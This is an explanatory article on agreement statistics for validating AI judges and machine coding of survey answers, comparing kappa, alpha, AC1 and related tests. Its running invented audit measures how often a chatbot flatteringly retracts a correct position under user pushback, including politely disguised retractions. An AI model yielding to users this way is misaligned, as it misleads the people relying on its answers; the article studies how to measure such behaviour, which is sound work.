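In the invented audit, an auditor who chose between judges by AC1 would pick a program that never flags anything over the real judge. At 5% prevalence, the program's AC1 is 0.95 and the real judge's is 0.93. The program's prevalence-adjusted kappa is also higher, at 0.90 compared with 0.885. A judge that flagged 8.75% of transcripts at random, without reading them, would get an AC1 of 0.85. Cohen's kappa is 0 for both the program and the random judge, and 0.55 for the real judge.

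Gwet's simulations don't remove this problem. He generated data with 95% prevalence and raters who either knew the right answer or tossed a coin, then compared each coefficient with the "true" reliability under that model. AC1 was at most 2.1% too low, while kappa was between 32% and 60% too low. But the simulated raters behaved exactly as AC1 assumes, including that a coin toss is equally likely to be wrong on either kind of text. The invented judge doesn't fit this model, because it gets 20% of retractions wrong but only 5% of the other transcripts. A real judge could easily be like this, since a polite half-retraction is harder to recognise than a flat refusal to change position.

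Krippendorff's position also has a weakness. If the two doctors had picked the same person, kappa would have been 1 instead of about 0, so the result depends entirely on one or two people out of 1,000. That fits the argument that a sample with few positives contains little evidence about whether coders can tell the categories apart. But it also means that "totally unreliable" is too strong, because the sample has far too few positives to show whether the doctors' test is good or bad.

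Kappa is only 0.22 in the table because the judge's 80 correct flags come with 495 false ones. Anyone who relied on those flags to find retractions would be wrong about six times out of seven. Lack of data doesn't explain the low value either. At 1% prevalence, 10,000 transcripts contain 100 retractions, which is enough for a fair estimate of how many the judge catches. A million transcripts would contain 10,000 retractions, and kappa would still be 0.22.

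The dispute is partly over the meaning of "reliability". Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, defines it as the ability to rely on something, in this case the coded data. *Do not force agreement* (2016) argues that intercoder reliability means the degree of agreement and that Krippendorff has arbitrarily redefined it. If reliability means agreement, 94% agreement should give a high score. But whatever the word means, an auditor needs to know whether the labels are usable, and AC1 provides very little evidence of that when the behaviour is rare.

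In *Assumptions behind Intercoder Reliability Indices*, Zhao, Liu and Deng (2012) examined 22 coefficients, found 24 assumptions behind them, most of them previously unexamined, and concluded that researchers need a new coefficient. A follow-up, *We Agreed to Measure Agreement*, reports that every coefficient in the review makes unrealistic assumptions about coders and that alpha makes the most. Krippendorff replied that "strange, almost conspiratorial uses of language" had misled Zhao, Liu and Deng.

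Kappa, pi and alpha suppose a coder who assigns labels at random in fixed proportions. Critics are right that no real coder does this, but the random coder can still serve as a standard of comparison, because a judge that can't beat random labels is useless however it produced its labels. AC1 depends much more on its assumptions being true, because it uses them to estimate how many labels were guesses.

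So kappa and alpha are better than AC1 at exposing a useless judge. But they are poor for comparing judges across different sets of transcripts, because they depend on prevalence as well as on the judge's error rates. An auditor should publish the full table of counts next to the coefficient so that readers can calculate sensitivity, specificity and Youden's J. Youden's J combines the other two and stays at 0.75 in every row of the prevalence table.

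### Where the thresholds come from

Many papers describe their kappa as "moderate" or "substantial". These labels come from *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977). Landis and Koch called a kappa below 0 poor, up to 0.20 slight, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect.

Landis and Koch wanted consistent wording to describe kappa values in one example, in which two neurologists, one from Winnipeg and one from New Orleans, sorted patients into four classes ranging from certain multiple sclerosis to probably or definitely not. The neurologists agreed on 43% of 149 patients in Winnipeg (kappa about 0.21) and 48% of 69 in New Orleans (kappa about 0.30). Landis and Koch call the divisions between their labels "clearly arbitrary" and offer no evidence that a kappa of 0.61 is adequate for any particular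 purpose.

Krippendorff's limits, from his work on content analysis, are stricter. Researchers commonly rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80, draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.80, and discard anything lower. These limits are also conventions, but Krippendorff sensibly advises setting the minimum according to how serious the consequences of a wrong conclusion would be. More error is acceptable when counting how often a chatbot is slightly too agreeable than when counting how often it encourages suicide.

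Neither scale transfers between tasks with different prevalence. On Landis and Koch's scale, the invented judge is "substantial" at 50% prevalence, "moderate" at 5% and "fair" at 1%. On Krippendorff's, a researcher could draw tentative conclusions from its labels at 50% but would discard them at 5%. To reach a kappa of 0.80 at 1% prevalence while still catching 80 of the 100 retractions, the judge would have to cut its false alarms from 495 to at most 19 in the 9,900 transcripts without retractions.

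This also makes the thresholds easy to game. An auditor whose judge scores 0.22 could raise the score to about 0.75, with the same judge and prompt, by picking a validation sample in which a fifth of the transcripts are retractions. Or the auditor could switch to AC1 and apply Landis and Koch's labels, which they wrote for kappa, so that an AC1 of 0.93 would count as "almost perfect".

A kappa threshold therefore needs to be reported with the prevalence of the behaviour, and two kappas are comparable only if their samples contain similar shares of positives. Human coders with a kappa of 0.55 on a rare behaviour may even be coding better than those with 0.75 on a common one.

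### Severity scores

Many judges give a score rather than a yes or no. Suppose people and a judge sort 200 transcripts into three levels, according to whether the model holds its position, wavers or retracts.

| Human label | Judge: holds | Judge: wavers | Judge: retracts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds | 150 | 9 | 1 | 160 |
| Wavers | 6 | 14 | 4 | 24 |
| Retracts | 0 | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| Total | 156 | 27 | 17 | 200 |

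They agree on 176 transcripts, or 88%, and ordinary kappa is 0.66. Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement as total, even though 23 of the 24 are only one level apart.

Weighted kappa, which Cohen introduced in 1968, weights each disagreement by its size. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the observed weighted disagreement to the weighted disagreement expected by chance. If a one-level disagreement counts half as much as a two-level one, weighted kappa is 0.74. Many researchers square the distances instead, so a one-level disagreement counts a quarter as much as a two-level one, and weighted kappa is 0.82.

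Depending on the weights, agreement on the same 200 pairs of labels can be below Krippendorff's lower limit or above his upper one. The auditor has to choose the weights before looking at the results, and should have a reason for the choice. If the audit will report the share of transcripts at the top level, confusing "wavers" with "retracts" changes that share, and a small weight on that disagreement would hide the problem. A separate yes-or-no kappa for the top level is better in that case.

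Cicchetti and Fleiss found in *Comparison of the Null Distributions of Weighted Kappa and the C Ordinal* that weighted kappa needs at least 20 to 100 cases to be valid, depending on the number of levels. That is the minimum for the statistical theory to work, and a useful estimate may need many more.

Alpha can also treat disagreements between neighbouring ratings as less serious, with any number of coders. In a worked example from Hayes and Krippendorff, five people rated a political challenger's chances in 40 newspaper articles on a four-point scale, from sure loser to likely winner. Not everyone rated every article. Alpha was 0.48 when the calculation ignored the order of the ratings and 0.76 when it used the order, because most of the disagreements were between neighbouring ratings.

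### Several codes for one text

Cohen's kappa assumes that each coder gives each text exactly one label, but the Pew survey allowed several codes per answer, and a transcript can contain both flattery and a false claim. The simplest solution is to treat each code as a separate yes-or-no question and calculate a coefficient for each.

Averaging these coefficients can hide a code that people apply inconsistently. Suppose two people check 200 transcripts for apologies and for invented sources. Each finds apologies in 80 transcripts, and both flag the same 72. Each finds invented sources in 6, but both flag only the same 3. Agreement is 92% for apologies and 97% for invented sources, while kappa is 0.83 and 0.48. The average kappa of 0.66 is not close to either value, and an auditor who saw only the percentages would think that invented sources were easier to code reliably.

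Alpha can also compare sets of codes, giving partial credit when two coders choose some of the same ones. Artstein and Poesio warn that there are several reasonable ways to measure the difference between two sets, and that these measures produce different alphas from the same data. An audit that reports a separate rate for each behaviour is better off with a separate coefficient for each one.

### Confidence intervals

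All of these coefficients are estimates when people check only a sample. Suppose the auditor draws 400 transcripts at random, 20 of them retractions, and the judge makes errors at its usual rates. Kappa is 0.55, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.39 to 0.71. That interval runs from "fair" to "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale. If people checked all 10,000 transcripts, a similar calculation would give an interval from 0.52 to 0.59.

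Testing whether kappa is above zero adds little here, because the lower end of the first interval is already above zero. Doing better than random labels is also a very low standard. Hayes and Krippendorff say researchers should ask whether the coding is close enough to perfect for the data to be usable.

Bootstrapping gives an interval for alpha by drawing thousands of new samples from the existing data and recalculating alpha each time. For the newspaper ratings, alpha was 0.76, with an interval from 0.71 to 0.81. The bootstrap also gave a 95% probability that the true alpha was below 0.80, but only about a 1% probability that it was below 0.70. An auditor can report this probability for whatever minimum the audit needs.

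AC1 usually has a much narrower interval. For the same 400 transcripts, the interval is about 0.91 to 0.96, and Gwet counts such precision in AC1's favour. But it includes 0.95, the score of the program that never flags anything, so the auditor can't use AC1 here to distinguish the judge from that program.

### Choosing a coefficient

For the invented audit, Krippendorff's alpha is the best choice for measuring agreement among the human labellers, especially if they divide the transcripts among themselves. Cohen's kappa is adequate for comparing the judge's labels with the humans' agreed labels, provided the auditor also publishes the table of counts.

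| Coefficient (value in the audit) | What coders would do by chance | Coders | Missing labels | Ordered categories | Proper use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement (94%) | No correction | Two, or averaged over pairs | No | No | A plain description, never on its own |
| Cohen's kappa (0.55) | Label at random, each at their own rate | Two | No | Only if weighted | One judge against one set of human labels |
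| Scott's pi (0.55) | Label at random, all at one pooled rate | Two | No | No | Two interchangeable coders testing a codebook |
| Fleiss's kappa (0.55, same as pi for two coders) | As for pi | Two or more | No, every text needs the same number | No | A fixed number of labels per text |
| Krippendorff's alpha (0.55) | As for pi, corrected for small samples | Two or more | Yes | Yes | Human coders who share the work, and severity scores |
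| Gwet's AC1 (0.93) | Guess on some texts, fewer when one label dominates | Two or more | No | No, AC2 is for partial agreement | A supplement to kappa or alpha, never the only evidence on a rare behaviour |
| Prevalence-adjusted kappa (0.885) | Use both labels equally often | Two | No | No | Percent agreement on another scale, with the same weakness |

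## How closely does machine coding of survey answers match human coding?

Computers were coding survey answers well before language models could. The simplest method is a list of rules. In 2013, DeBell wanted rules for coding the ANES knowledge questions that were explicit enough for anyone to apply, and rules like that are already close to a program. For example, a program could give one code to answers containing "chief justice" and another to answers containing "justice" without "chief". It would apply its rules the same way every time, and anyone could read them. But it couldn't code "main guy on the Supreme Court" unless somebody had anticipated that phrase.

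Trained classifiers learn which wording goes with which code from a thousand or more answers that people have already coded. Support vector machines, an older type, usually rely on the words themselves. Newer classifiers build on a language model such as BERT, which represents texts with similar meanings in similar ways, so they can often handle a word that never appeared in the coded answers. Both types need fresh human-coded answers for each new question, and usually for each language.

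Large language models such as GPT-4 and Claude can be given a codebook in plain language and need few or no examples. This would save a lot of work if they coded as well as people do.

### The most important issue facing Britain

Mellon, Bailey and colleagues (2024), in *Do AIs know what the most important issue is?*, compared machine and human coding of answers from the British Election Study's online panel, which asks people to name the most important issue facing the country. One person had already sorted the answers into 50 categories. A second person, with an hour's training, coded 1,000 answers from each of three test sets, as did six language models and three trained classifiers. The paper's "accuracy" is percent agreement with the first person, meaning the percentage of answers that a coder put in the same category as that person did.

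| Coder | All answers | Each distinct answer once | Answers that had not appeared in earlier waves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second human coder | 94.7% | 86.6% | 88.6% |
| Claude-1.3, from 2023 | 93.9% | 81.0% | 80.9% |
| Best trained classifier | 93.5% | 74.3% | 77.8% |

The model nearly ties with the human in the first column and falls clearly behind in the other two. The first test set has 81,266 answers but only 14,923 different ones, so each different answer appears more than five times on average, and a coder who gets the common ones right gets credit for every repetition. The human also coded only 1,000 answers, which puts the 0.8-point gap in the first column within sampling error, but not the 7.7-point gap in the last.

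Much of the disagreement was between neighbouring categories. When Mellon and colleagues merged the 50 categories into 13, Claude-1.3 reached 97.5% on all answers and the human reached 97.0%. Merging made a bigger difference for weaker models. Llama-2, an open model from Meta, matched the first coder on 50% of the distinct answers with 50 categories and 80% with 13.

The classifier in the last column was trained on about 576,000 coded answers, yet Claude-1.3 outperformed it with a prompt containing three examples. The researchers point out, however, that this may be close to a best case. People's answers about the economy or immigration resemble a great deal of the web text that language models learn from.

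### Twenty-two reasons for taking part in a survey

von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Using Large Language Models for Coding German Open-Ended Survey Responses*, chose a less familiar topic. A German panel survey asks its members every year why they take part. Two survey researchers independently coded 5,072 of the replies into 22 categories, such as interest, the payment, duty, and helping science. Their kappa was 0.91, and a more senior expert settled the remaining disagreements. These are unusually good reference labels.

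The study tested three models, mostly in November 2024: OpenAI's GPT-4o and two open models that researchers can run on their own machines, Llama 3.2 (a small version with 3 billion parameters) and Mistral NeMo. Each model coded the answers using three different prompts. The first had only the category names, the second added a description of each category, and the third gave one example per category. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o, training it further on 4,048 of the coded answers and testing it on the other 1,024.

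von der Heyde and colleagues score the models by macro F1. F1 measures how well a coder handles one category:

F1 = 2 × true positives ÷ (2 × true positives + false alarms + misses)

F1 is 1 for perfect coding and 0 for a coder who never uses the category correctly. In the invented audit, the judge has 400 true positives, 475 false alarms and 100 misses, so its F1 for retractions is 800 ÷ 1,375, or 0.58. The formula leaves out correct negatives, so the program that never flags anything has an F1 of 0 despite its 95% agreement. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for all the categories, so a category with 20 answers counts as much as one with 1,000.

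| Instructions | GPT-4o | Mistral NeMo | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category names only | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Names and descriptions | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| One example per category | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.87 | not tested | not tested |

Better instructions helped the two open models a lot, but neither did as well as GPT-4o did with only the category names. The researchers called only the fine-tuned model's performance satisfactory.

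All three models coded the most common reasons well, with F1 scores around 0.9 for the payment, interest and fun. The models without fine-tuning did very poorly on the next two most common categories, the catch-alls "no reason" and "other". F1 scores for these two and for a category covering miscellaneous features of the survey were between about 0.02 and 0.3.

The human coders used "no reason" for entries such as "don't know", "xxx" and "???". GPT-4o often treated these as if there were no answer to code, and it gave no category at all to more than 60% of them. A researcher could probably fix much of this with a clearer instruction, or by having an ordinary program code the question marks, as Pew did with blank answers. But more than half of GPT-4o's shortfall must have come from the 19 categories that aren't catch-alls. Its best macro F1 without fine-tuning was 0.29 below perfect, and the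 three catch-alls can lower the score by at most 0.14.

These errors changed the survey's results. Without fine-tuning, the models put far fewer answers under "other" than people did, although it was one of the five most common categories in the human coding. Llama and Mistral coded too many answers as curiosity. Mistral also coded too many as wanting to give an opinion and somewhat too many as wanting to help society or science, so its percentages made the panel look more public-spirited than the human coding did.

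Fine-tuned GPT-4o produced almost exactly the same distribution of codes as the human coders, even though its F1 of 0.87 means it still miscoded a fair number of answers. Its mistakes must have roughly cancelled out. That is fine for reporting percentages from this survey, but less so for studying which people gave which reason. The test answers were a random part of the same data, so the mistakes might stop cancelling out in future surveys if people's motives changed.

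Fine-tuning also gives up most of the labour savings, because it needs thousands of answers that people have already coded. An earlier team's support vector machine, which was trained on 5,000 coded answers to this question, reached a median F1 across categories of 0.83. The fine-tuned language model reached 0.88, and the best language model without fine-tuning reached only 0.72.

### Consistent and wrong

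von der Heyde and colleagues ran every model twice on the same answers. They had set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the model's choice of words, to zero. Mistral NeMo returned exactly the same labels both times under all three kinds of instruction, which is perfect intracoder reliability. With category names only, its macro F1 was 0.40. It made the same mistakes twice.

The study measures repeatability with an intraclass correlation, which was between 0.94 and 1.00 for every model and prompt. This is an odd choice for unordered categories, because an intraclass correlation is meant for numbers. With two blood pressure readings from each patient, for example, it compares the differences between one patient's readings with the differences between patients. To use it on categories, a researcher has to assign them arbitrary numbers.

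Suppose a model codes 100 answers twice, using three categories. Each run codes 40 answers as interest, 30 as curiosity and 30 as payment. Ninety answers keep their code, five move from interest to curiosity, and five move from curiosity to interest. If interest is numbered 1, curiosity 2 and payment 3, the intraclass correlation is 0.93. If payment is 2 and curiosity 3, the correlation falls to 0.71, because each changed code now differs by two instead of one. Cohen's kappa is 0.85 however the categories are numbered.

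In this example, the values from different numberings average about the same as kappa, so with 22 categories the published figures are probably close to kappa. Mistral's score would be 1.00 under any numbering. Still, kappa and the percentage of unchanged labels would have been better measures and easier to interpret.

Hudde and Taflinger (2026), in *A Golden Era for Open-Ended Questions?*, report how often newer models gave the same codes when run repeatedly. Models set to a temperature of zero gave the same codes to more than 99% of answers across runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 doesn't let users set the temperature, and any two of its three runs agreed on only 92 to 94% of answers. But a less repeatable model can be more accurate. GPT-5.2 matched the researchers' own coding better than two student assistants did, while Mistral Small 4, run at a temperature of zero, did considerably worse than the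 students.

Even if 99% of an AI judge's labels stay the same on a second run, the auditor still has to compare them with human labels.

### Better than student assistants

Hudde and Taflinger's task was harder than sorting one-line reasons. They asked 1,419 Americans aged 20 to 33 why they would or wouldn't date a supporter of the other party, and the answers averaged 15 words. The 15 codes distinguish, for example, people who refuse because they think badly of the other side from people who refuse because they expect arguments. The two researchers developed the codes and agreed on a reference label for every answer. The students and eight models then coded all the answers using the same instructions, which were about two pages long.

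Claude Opus 4.5 had a kappa of 0.72 against the reference labels, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 0.71. The two students had 0.65 and 0.66 against the same labels, and 0.60 with each other. Adding 200 coded answers to the prompt helped nearly every model.

This is good evidence that the best models of late 2025 can beat a typical research assistant at this kind of coding. The weaker models couldn't, and GPT-5 nano, the smallest of OpenAI's three, scored well below the students. A kappa of 0.72, though higher than the students', is below the 0.80 that Krippendorff recommends before researchers rely on data (he set that threshold for alpha, which is usually close to kappa).

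The models were highly accurate on the 56% of answers for which both students had chosen the reference code, and much less accurate on the rest. Some of the remaining answers are hard for anybody to code. One person was happy to date a Republican and didn't care about parties, "as long as they have common sense". The answer first expresses unconditional willingness, then adds a condition.

### Too many codes

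Each answer in the German survey got one code, as did nearly all answers in the dating study. When an answer can have several codes, language models tend to assign too many.

Soria (2026), in *High Agreement, Different Stories*, compared eight language models with a human consensus on 3,200 answers from a study of social networks in the San Francisco area. The models agreed with the consensus on 82 to 97% of the answers in each category, but even the best model matched the consensus on the full set of codes for fewer than 60% of the answers.

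The two results are compatible. The study involved a little over 19,000 yes-or-no coding decisions, or about six per answer. If a model gets each decision right 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all six right for only 53% of the answers. Agreement on a single category is also easy to achieve when most answers don't belong in it.

The models erred mostly by assigning too many categories. They assigned 67% more per answer than people did, and the excess was largest in categories that required interpretation. In *Model Diversity Over Model Size*, Soria describes the models as defaulting to "yes" when uncertain, which gives them high sensitivity but many false positives.

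High agreement can easily hide this. In the invented audit, the judge matches 94% of the human labels, but its labels give a rate of 8.75% instead of 5%.

Langer Research, an American polling firm, found the same tendency in a less successful trial, described in *A Pilot Test of AI Coding of Open-Ended Survey Responses*. In the summer of 2025, the firm gave Claude Opus 4 a spreadsheet of 1,166 answers to a question about what was going well in local public schools in Texas. The firm's own analysts had coded the answers into 45 categories. For 71% of the answers, at least one of the model's codes didn't match the analysts' codes. Where the model assigned any codes, it averaged 1.5 per answer, compared with the analysts' 1.2.

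Some of the model's errors were bizarre. It coded "sports" as food and nourishment, and "access to meals" as both sports and graduation rates. It coded "I think Texas public schools are declining" as a positive attitude towards public education.

Claude Opus 4 more likely lost track of the rows or columns of a very large table than failed to tell sports from food. Langer Research used the ordinary web interface and gave the model all the answers at once, with category names but no descriptions. Mellon and colleagues sent only 25 answers at a time because larger batches made some models worse, and Hudde and Taflinger usually sent ten, after finding that a batch of 50 sometimes came back with only 47 codes. So the 71% is better evidence against Langer Research's method than against the model.

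The paper also doesn't report how often Langer's two coders disagreed before reconciling their codes, so the figure can't be compared with human agreement. With 45 categories and several codes per answer, two people would also often fail to match exactly. Still, at least two other organisations reported similar difficulties at a 2025 conference of American pollsters. AI coding matched manual coding 76% of the time at ICF, a consulting firm, and 75% of the time at the Harris Poll.

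### When the errors depend on who is answering

Soria found that models' coding matched human coding less often for answers from some demographic groups, which makes the overall error rate more worrying. Part of the gap arose because some answers were longer, less clear or more unusual than others, but some of it remained after accounting for those differences.

A model whose error rates differ between groups can create a difference where none exists. In an invented example, 10% of both men and women say they moved house because they were lonely. A model identifies all of these answers, but also wrongly codes 3% of the men's other answers and 9% of the women's as loneliness, perhaps because the women wrote more. The resulting rates are 12.7% for men and 18.1% for women, although the model agrees with human coders on about 95% of all answers.

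For the sample as a whole, the models and the human coders ranked the categories in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.75. The best models got the direction of demographic differences right about 80% of the time, though guessing would be right about half the time. Some of the errors probably involved differences too small to matter, but Soria warns that over-assigned codes can lead researchers to report patterns that the human coding doesn't support. The models did best on concrete questions, such as why people had moved or how they made friends.

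Hudde and Taflinger found a more reassuring result. Their respondents had also rated fictional dating profiles, so the researchers could check whether people who wrote that they were unwilling to date across party lines rated profiles from the other party lower. They rated them much lower. The effect was almost the same size whether the researchers, the students or any of the models had coded the answers, so even the weaker models were good enough for this analysis.

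But this test was more lenient because it combined the 15 codes into four groups (unwilling, depends, willing and other), so a model could confuse two reasons for refusing without affecting the result. The difference between willing and unwilling people was also large. Coding errors that barely affect a large difference between broad groups can still reverse a small difference between narrow ones, and Soria's comparisons included more of these narrow groups. The dating study therefore offers little reassurance to a researcher who wants to compare, say, older and younger people on one specific theme.

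### Coding without a codebook

Sometimes researchers have no categories and want the coder to create them. In *LLMs for Survey Text Analysis*, Bergmann, Gheorghiu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 and human coders do this for 903 answers to six questions from a survey of European PhD students.

Kappa doesn't work here because the two coders use different categories. The study instead uses the adjusted Rand index, which measures how often the coders agree on whether two answers belong in the same category, whatever the categories are called. The index is corrected for chance, so random grouping scores about 0 and identical grouping scores 1.

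Suppose a person sorts six answers about money, putting three under "pay" and three under "housing". A model sorts them the same way but puts one of the "pay" answers in a new category, "scholarships". Six answers make 15 pairs, and the two coders agree on whether the answers in a pair belong together for 13 of them, or 87%. They disagree only on the two pairs that link the moved answer to the other "pay" answers. After the correction for chance, the index is 0.71.

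The index for GPT-5.4 and the human coders averaged 0.61 but varied widely between questions. It was 0.35 for a question about how to improve students' finances and 0.85 for a final question asking whether respondents had anything to add. The coders also grouped their codes into broader themes, and agreement on the themes ranged from 0.31 to 0.70.

These values can't be compared with agreement between people, because only one person coded each question and nobody knows how well two people would have agreed on these answers. Bergmann and colleagues consider the values close to the humans' consistency of 0.68, but that figure measures how well each person's detailed codes matched the same person's themes. The highest value in the study, 0.89, is the equivalent figure for the model on one question, so it doesn't measure agreement with a human either.

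A low index here doesn't necessarily mean the coding is bad, since one coder can reasonably separate scholarships from pay while another combines them. But the choice affects what a survey can report. When Langer Research let Claude Opus 4 invent its own categories, the model created 21 where the analysts had 45. It put parents' involvement under "community involvement", so those codes couldn't be used to count how many people praised the parents.

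### What a good overall figure can hide

Language models come closest to people when the answers are short, the categories are concrete and each answer gets one code. The survey organisation NORC tested GPT-4o on the answers people wrote after choosing "other" in a question about race. Yan, Sepulvado and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence to Code “Other/Specify” Responses in Surveys*, report that it was right 94 to 100% of the time for three of the text boxes and 89% for the vaguest, "some other race". Three senior staff members reviewed the model's codes, which is an easier test than coding the answers blind. In one error, the model coded "Taiwanese American" as "other Asian", which is sensible, but NORC's rules count Taiwanese as Chinese.

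Pew Research Center now uses GPT-4o to spot bogus answers in online polls, a job it gave a senior researcher in 2020. In Pew's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, the model agreed with human coders on 89% of 1,200 answers. Pew had repeatedly adjusted the prompt to reduce errors on those same answers, so agreement on new ones may be somewhat lower. After people had finished coding, Pew also added a category for answers that an AI had probably written. It counted those answers as "relevant" when it checked the model, so the 89% doesn't measure how well GPT-4o can tell an AI's answer from a person's.

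Matching human coders can be a low standard when the texts are difficult. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 with the original coders of several sets of political texts. On one set, Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.44 between the models and the coders, and 0.45 among the coders themselves. By Krippendorff's standard, both values are low enough that a researcher should discard the models' codes and the coders' codes.

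A model can also match human coders on average but do badly on the cases that matter most. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) tested 46 models on 150 synthetic transcripts about people's needs in a crisis. Several were about as reliable overall as experienced human coders. But the models differed in how well they recognised two things an aid agency would not want to miss: needs that people only hinted at, and concerns about physical safety and discrimination.

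The invented audit could have the same problem. Suppose 400 of the 500 retractions are blunt ("You're right, I was wrong") and 100 are polite and indirect. The judge detects 380 of the blunt ones but only 20 of the polite ones. That is 400 of 500, so its sensitivity is still 0.80 and its agreement with the human labels is still 94%.

The developer then releases a new version of the audited model, which gives in to users just as often but more politely, with 100 blunt retractions and 400 polite ones. The judge catches 95 of the blunt retractions and 80 of the polite ones. With the same 475 false alarms, it flags 650 transcripts instead of 875. The reported rate falls from 8.75% to 6.5%, even though only the wording of the retractions has changed. To notice this, the auditor would have to check the judge's sensitivity to polite retractions separately, and check it again for the new version.

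## When can a judge replace a human coder, and what if the humans disagree?

AI researchers often accept a judge if it agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. This standard seems fair because it doesn't require the judge to match one person's labels more closely than another careful person could.

Researchers apply the rule in several ways. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark for undesirable behaviour by AI models, had six people label 30 replies each. It accepted its judge because the kappa between the judge and the people, 0.71, was within 0.05 of the kappa between the people. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) calls a judge "human-like" if its average kappa is within one standard deviation of the human average, which was 0.80. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compared its judges with five experts, and each judge's kappa fell inside the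 range for pairs of experts. On one of the three scores, the judge's kappa of 0.82 was at the bottom of the experts' range, which went up to 0.91.

### Careless people make the test easier

Suppose two careful coders and two careless coders each label all 10,000 transcripts from the invented audit. Each careful coder misses 5% of the retractions and wrongly flags 0.5% of the other transcripts, while each careless coder misses 30% and wrongly flags 4%. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, as before, and the errors of the coders and the judge are all independent.

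| Human labellers | Kappa between the two people | Kappa between the judge and either person | Does the judge pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.86 | 0.52 | No |
| Careless | 0.31 | 0.32 | Yes |

The judge is the same in both rows, and it passes in the second only because the human coders are worse. An auditor could therefore get a judge to pass by hiring careless coders.

A mismatched comparison can exaggerate the judge's performance further. A judge usually agrees better with a group's majority vote or average than with any one member, because individual mistakes partly cancel out. With three careless people, the judge's kappa against their majority vote would be 0.45, while the kappa between two individuals would be 0.31. Comparing these figures makes the judge look much better than a human, although the judge and the human are about equal on a like-for-like comparison.

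*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found this effect in real ratings by three people and five language models. When compared with the average human score, the models seemed to outdo the people at rating task quality. When compared with individuals, they reached only 88% of the human level of agreement on task quality, and 58% and 66% on two more subjective criteria. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) that well-prompted judges match or exceed human agreement in subjective domains.

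Small samples are another problem. *EUDAIMONIA*'s human kappa comes from 90 pairs of labels, so its margin of error is roughly ±0.15. A gap of only 0.05 between two such kappas is weak evidence that the judge is as consistent as a person.

### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) replaced the rule of thumb with a statistical test of whether the judge represents a group of human labellers as well as a member of that group does.

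Suppose Ana, Ben, Chloe and the judge each label the same 100 transcripts. The test first leaves out Ana and compares her labels and the judge's with Ben's and Chloe's. On each transcript, either Ana or the judge wins by matching more of the other two labels. They tie if they match equally many, as they always do when they choose the same label.

Suppose the judge beats Ana on 4 of 100 transcripts, Ana beats the judge on 6, and they tie on the other 90. Then the judge did at least as well as Ana on 94% of the transcripts, and Ana did at least as well as the judge on 96%.

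The judge is slightly behind, but it is also much cheaper. Calderon and colleagues therefore subtract an allowance, written ε, from the human's figure. With an allowance of 0.15, the judge's 0.94 has to beat 0.81 instead of 0.96. A t-test then checks whether the judge's lead over this reduced figure could easily be due to the choice of transcripts:

t = (human's share − judge's share − ε) ÷ (s ÷ √n)

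Here n is the number of transcripts, and s is the standard deviation of the results when a win for Ana counts as 1, a win for the judge as −1 and a tie as 0. In the example s is 0.317, so t is (0.02 − 0.15) ÷ 0.0317, or −4.1. If the judge were worse than the allowance permits, the probability of a result this favourable to it (the p-value) would be far below 0.001, so the judge is counted as winning against Ana. With an allowance of 0.05, t would be −0.9 and the judge would not win.

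The test then repeats the comparison with Ben left out and again with Chloe left out. Three comparisons give the judge three chances to win by chance, so Calderon and colleagues apply the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which sets stricter limits on the p-values. The judge passes the whole test if it beats at least half of the people. With three people, it must beat at least two, which it does if its two lowest p-values are no more than 0.018 or if all three are no more than 0.027.

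Calderon and colleagues recommend at least three human coders, because with only two the test shows which coder the judge resembles more. They found that 50 to 100 items are usually enough, although an allowance of 0.1 typically requires 100 to 150. The t-test itself needs at least 30 items.

The suggested allowances are 0.2 when the humans are experts, 0.15 for skilled labellers such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowd workers. The judge gets more leeway against experts because they cost more, and because unreliable human labels call for a stricter test.

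The allowance strongly affects the verdict. In this analysis by Calderon and colleagues, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset when the allowance was above 0.3, and nearly every model failed when it was below 0.05. An auditor should choose the allowance before seeing any results, as with the weights in weighted kappa.

### Results on ten datasets

Calderon and colleagues tried the test on six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The ten datasets ranged from restaurant reviews to photographs of skin lesions. With plain instructions, at least one model passed the test on eight of them. With four worked examples added to the prompt, two models passed on a ninth, where the task was to rate summaries of news articles. No model passed on the tenth, where the task was to choose the better of two chatbot conversations.

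Overall results hid large differences between questions within a task. On the skin photographs, every model that could process images passed on questions about colour but struggled with questions about shape. In a study of replies to queer teenagers, every model passed on the question of whether a reply was sensitive but failed on four of the other nine questions.

The results also show that the test has the same weakness as the simpler rule. GPT-4o passed on a task that involved sorting pairs of words into 16 types of relationship, although it matched the majority label only 38% of the time. It failed on the chatbot conversations, where it matched the majority 68% of the time. The people sorting the word pairs had agreed with each other only 33% of the time, so a judge could easily do as well as one of them.

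Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this. They advise researchers always to report how well the humans agreed and, when agreement is low, to use more items and an allowance below 0.1. They also defend passing a mediocre judge in such cases, because the test is meant to show whether the judge is a fair substitute for hiring another person of the same kind. That is reasonable for this purpose, but replacing an unreliable coder with an equally unreliable program only reduces the cost of the labels and doesn't make them more reliable.

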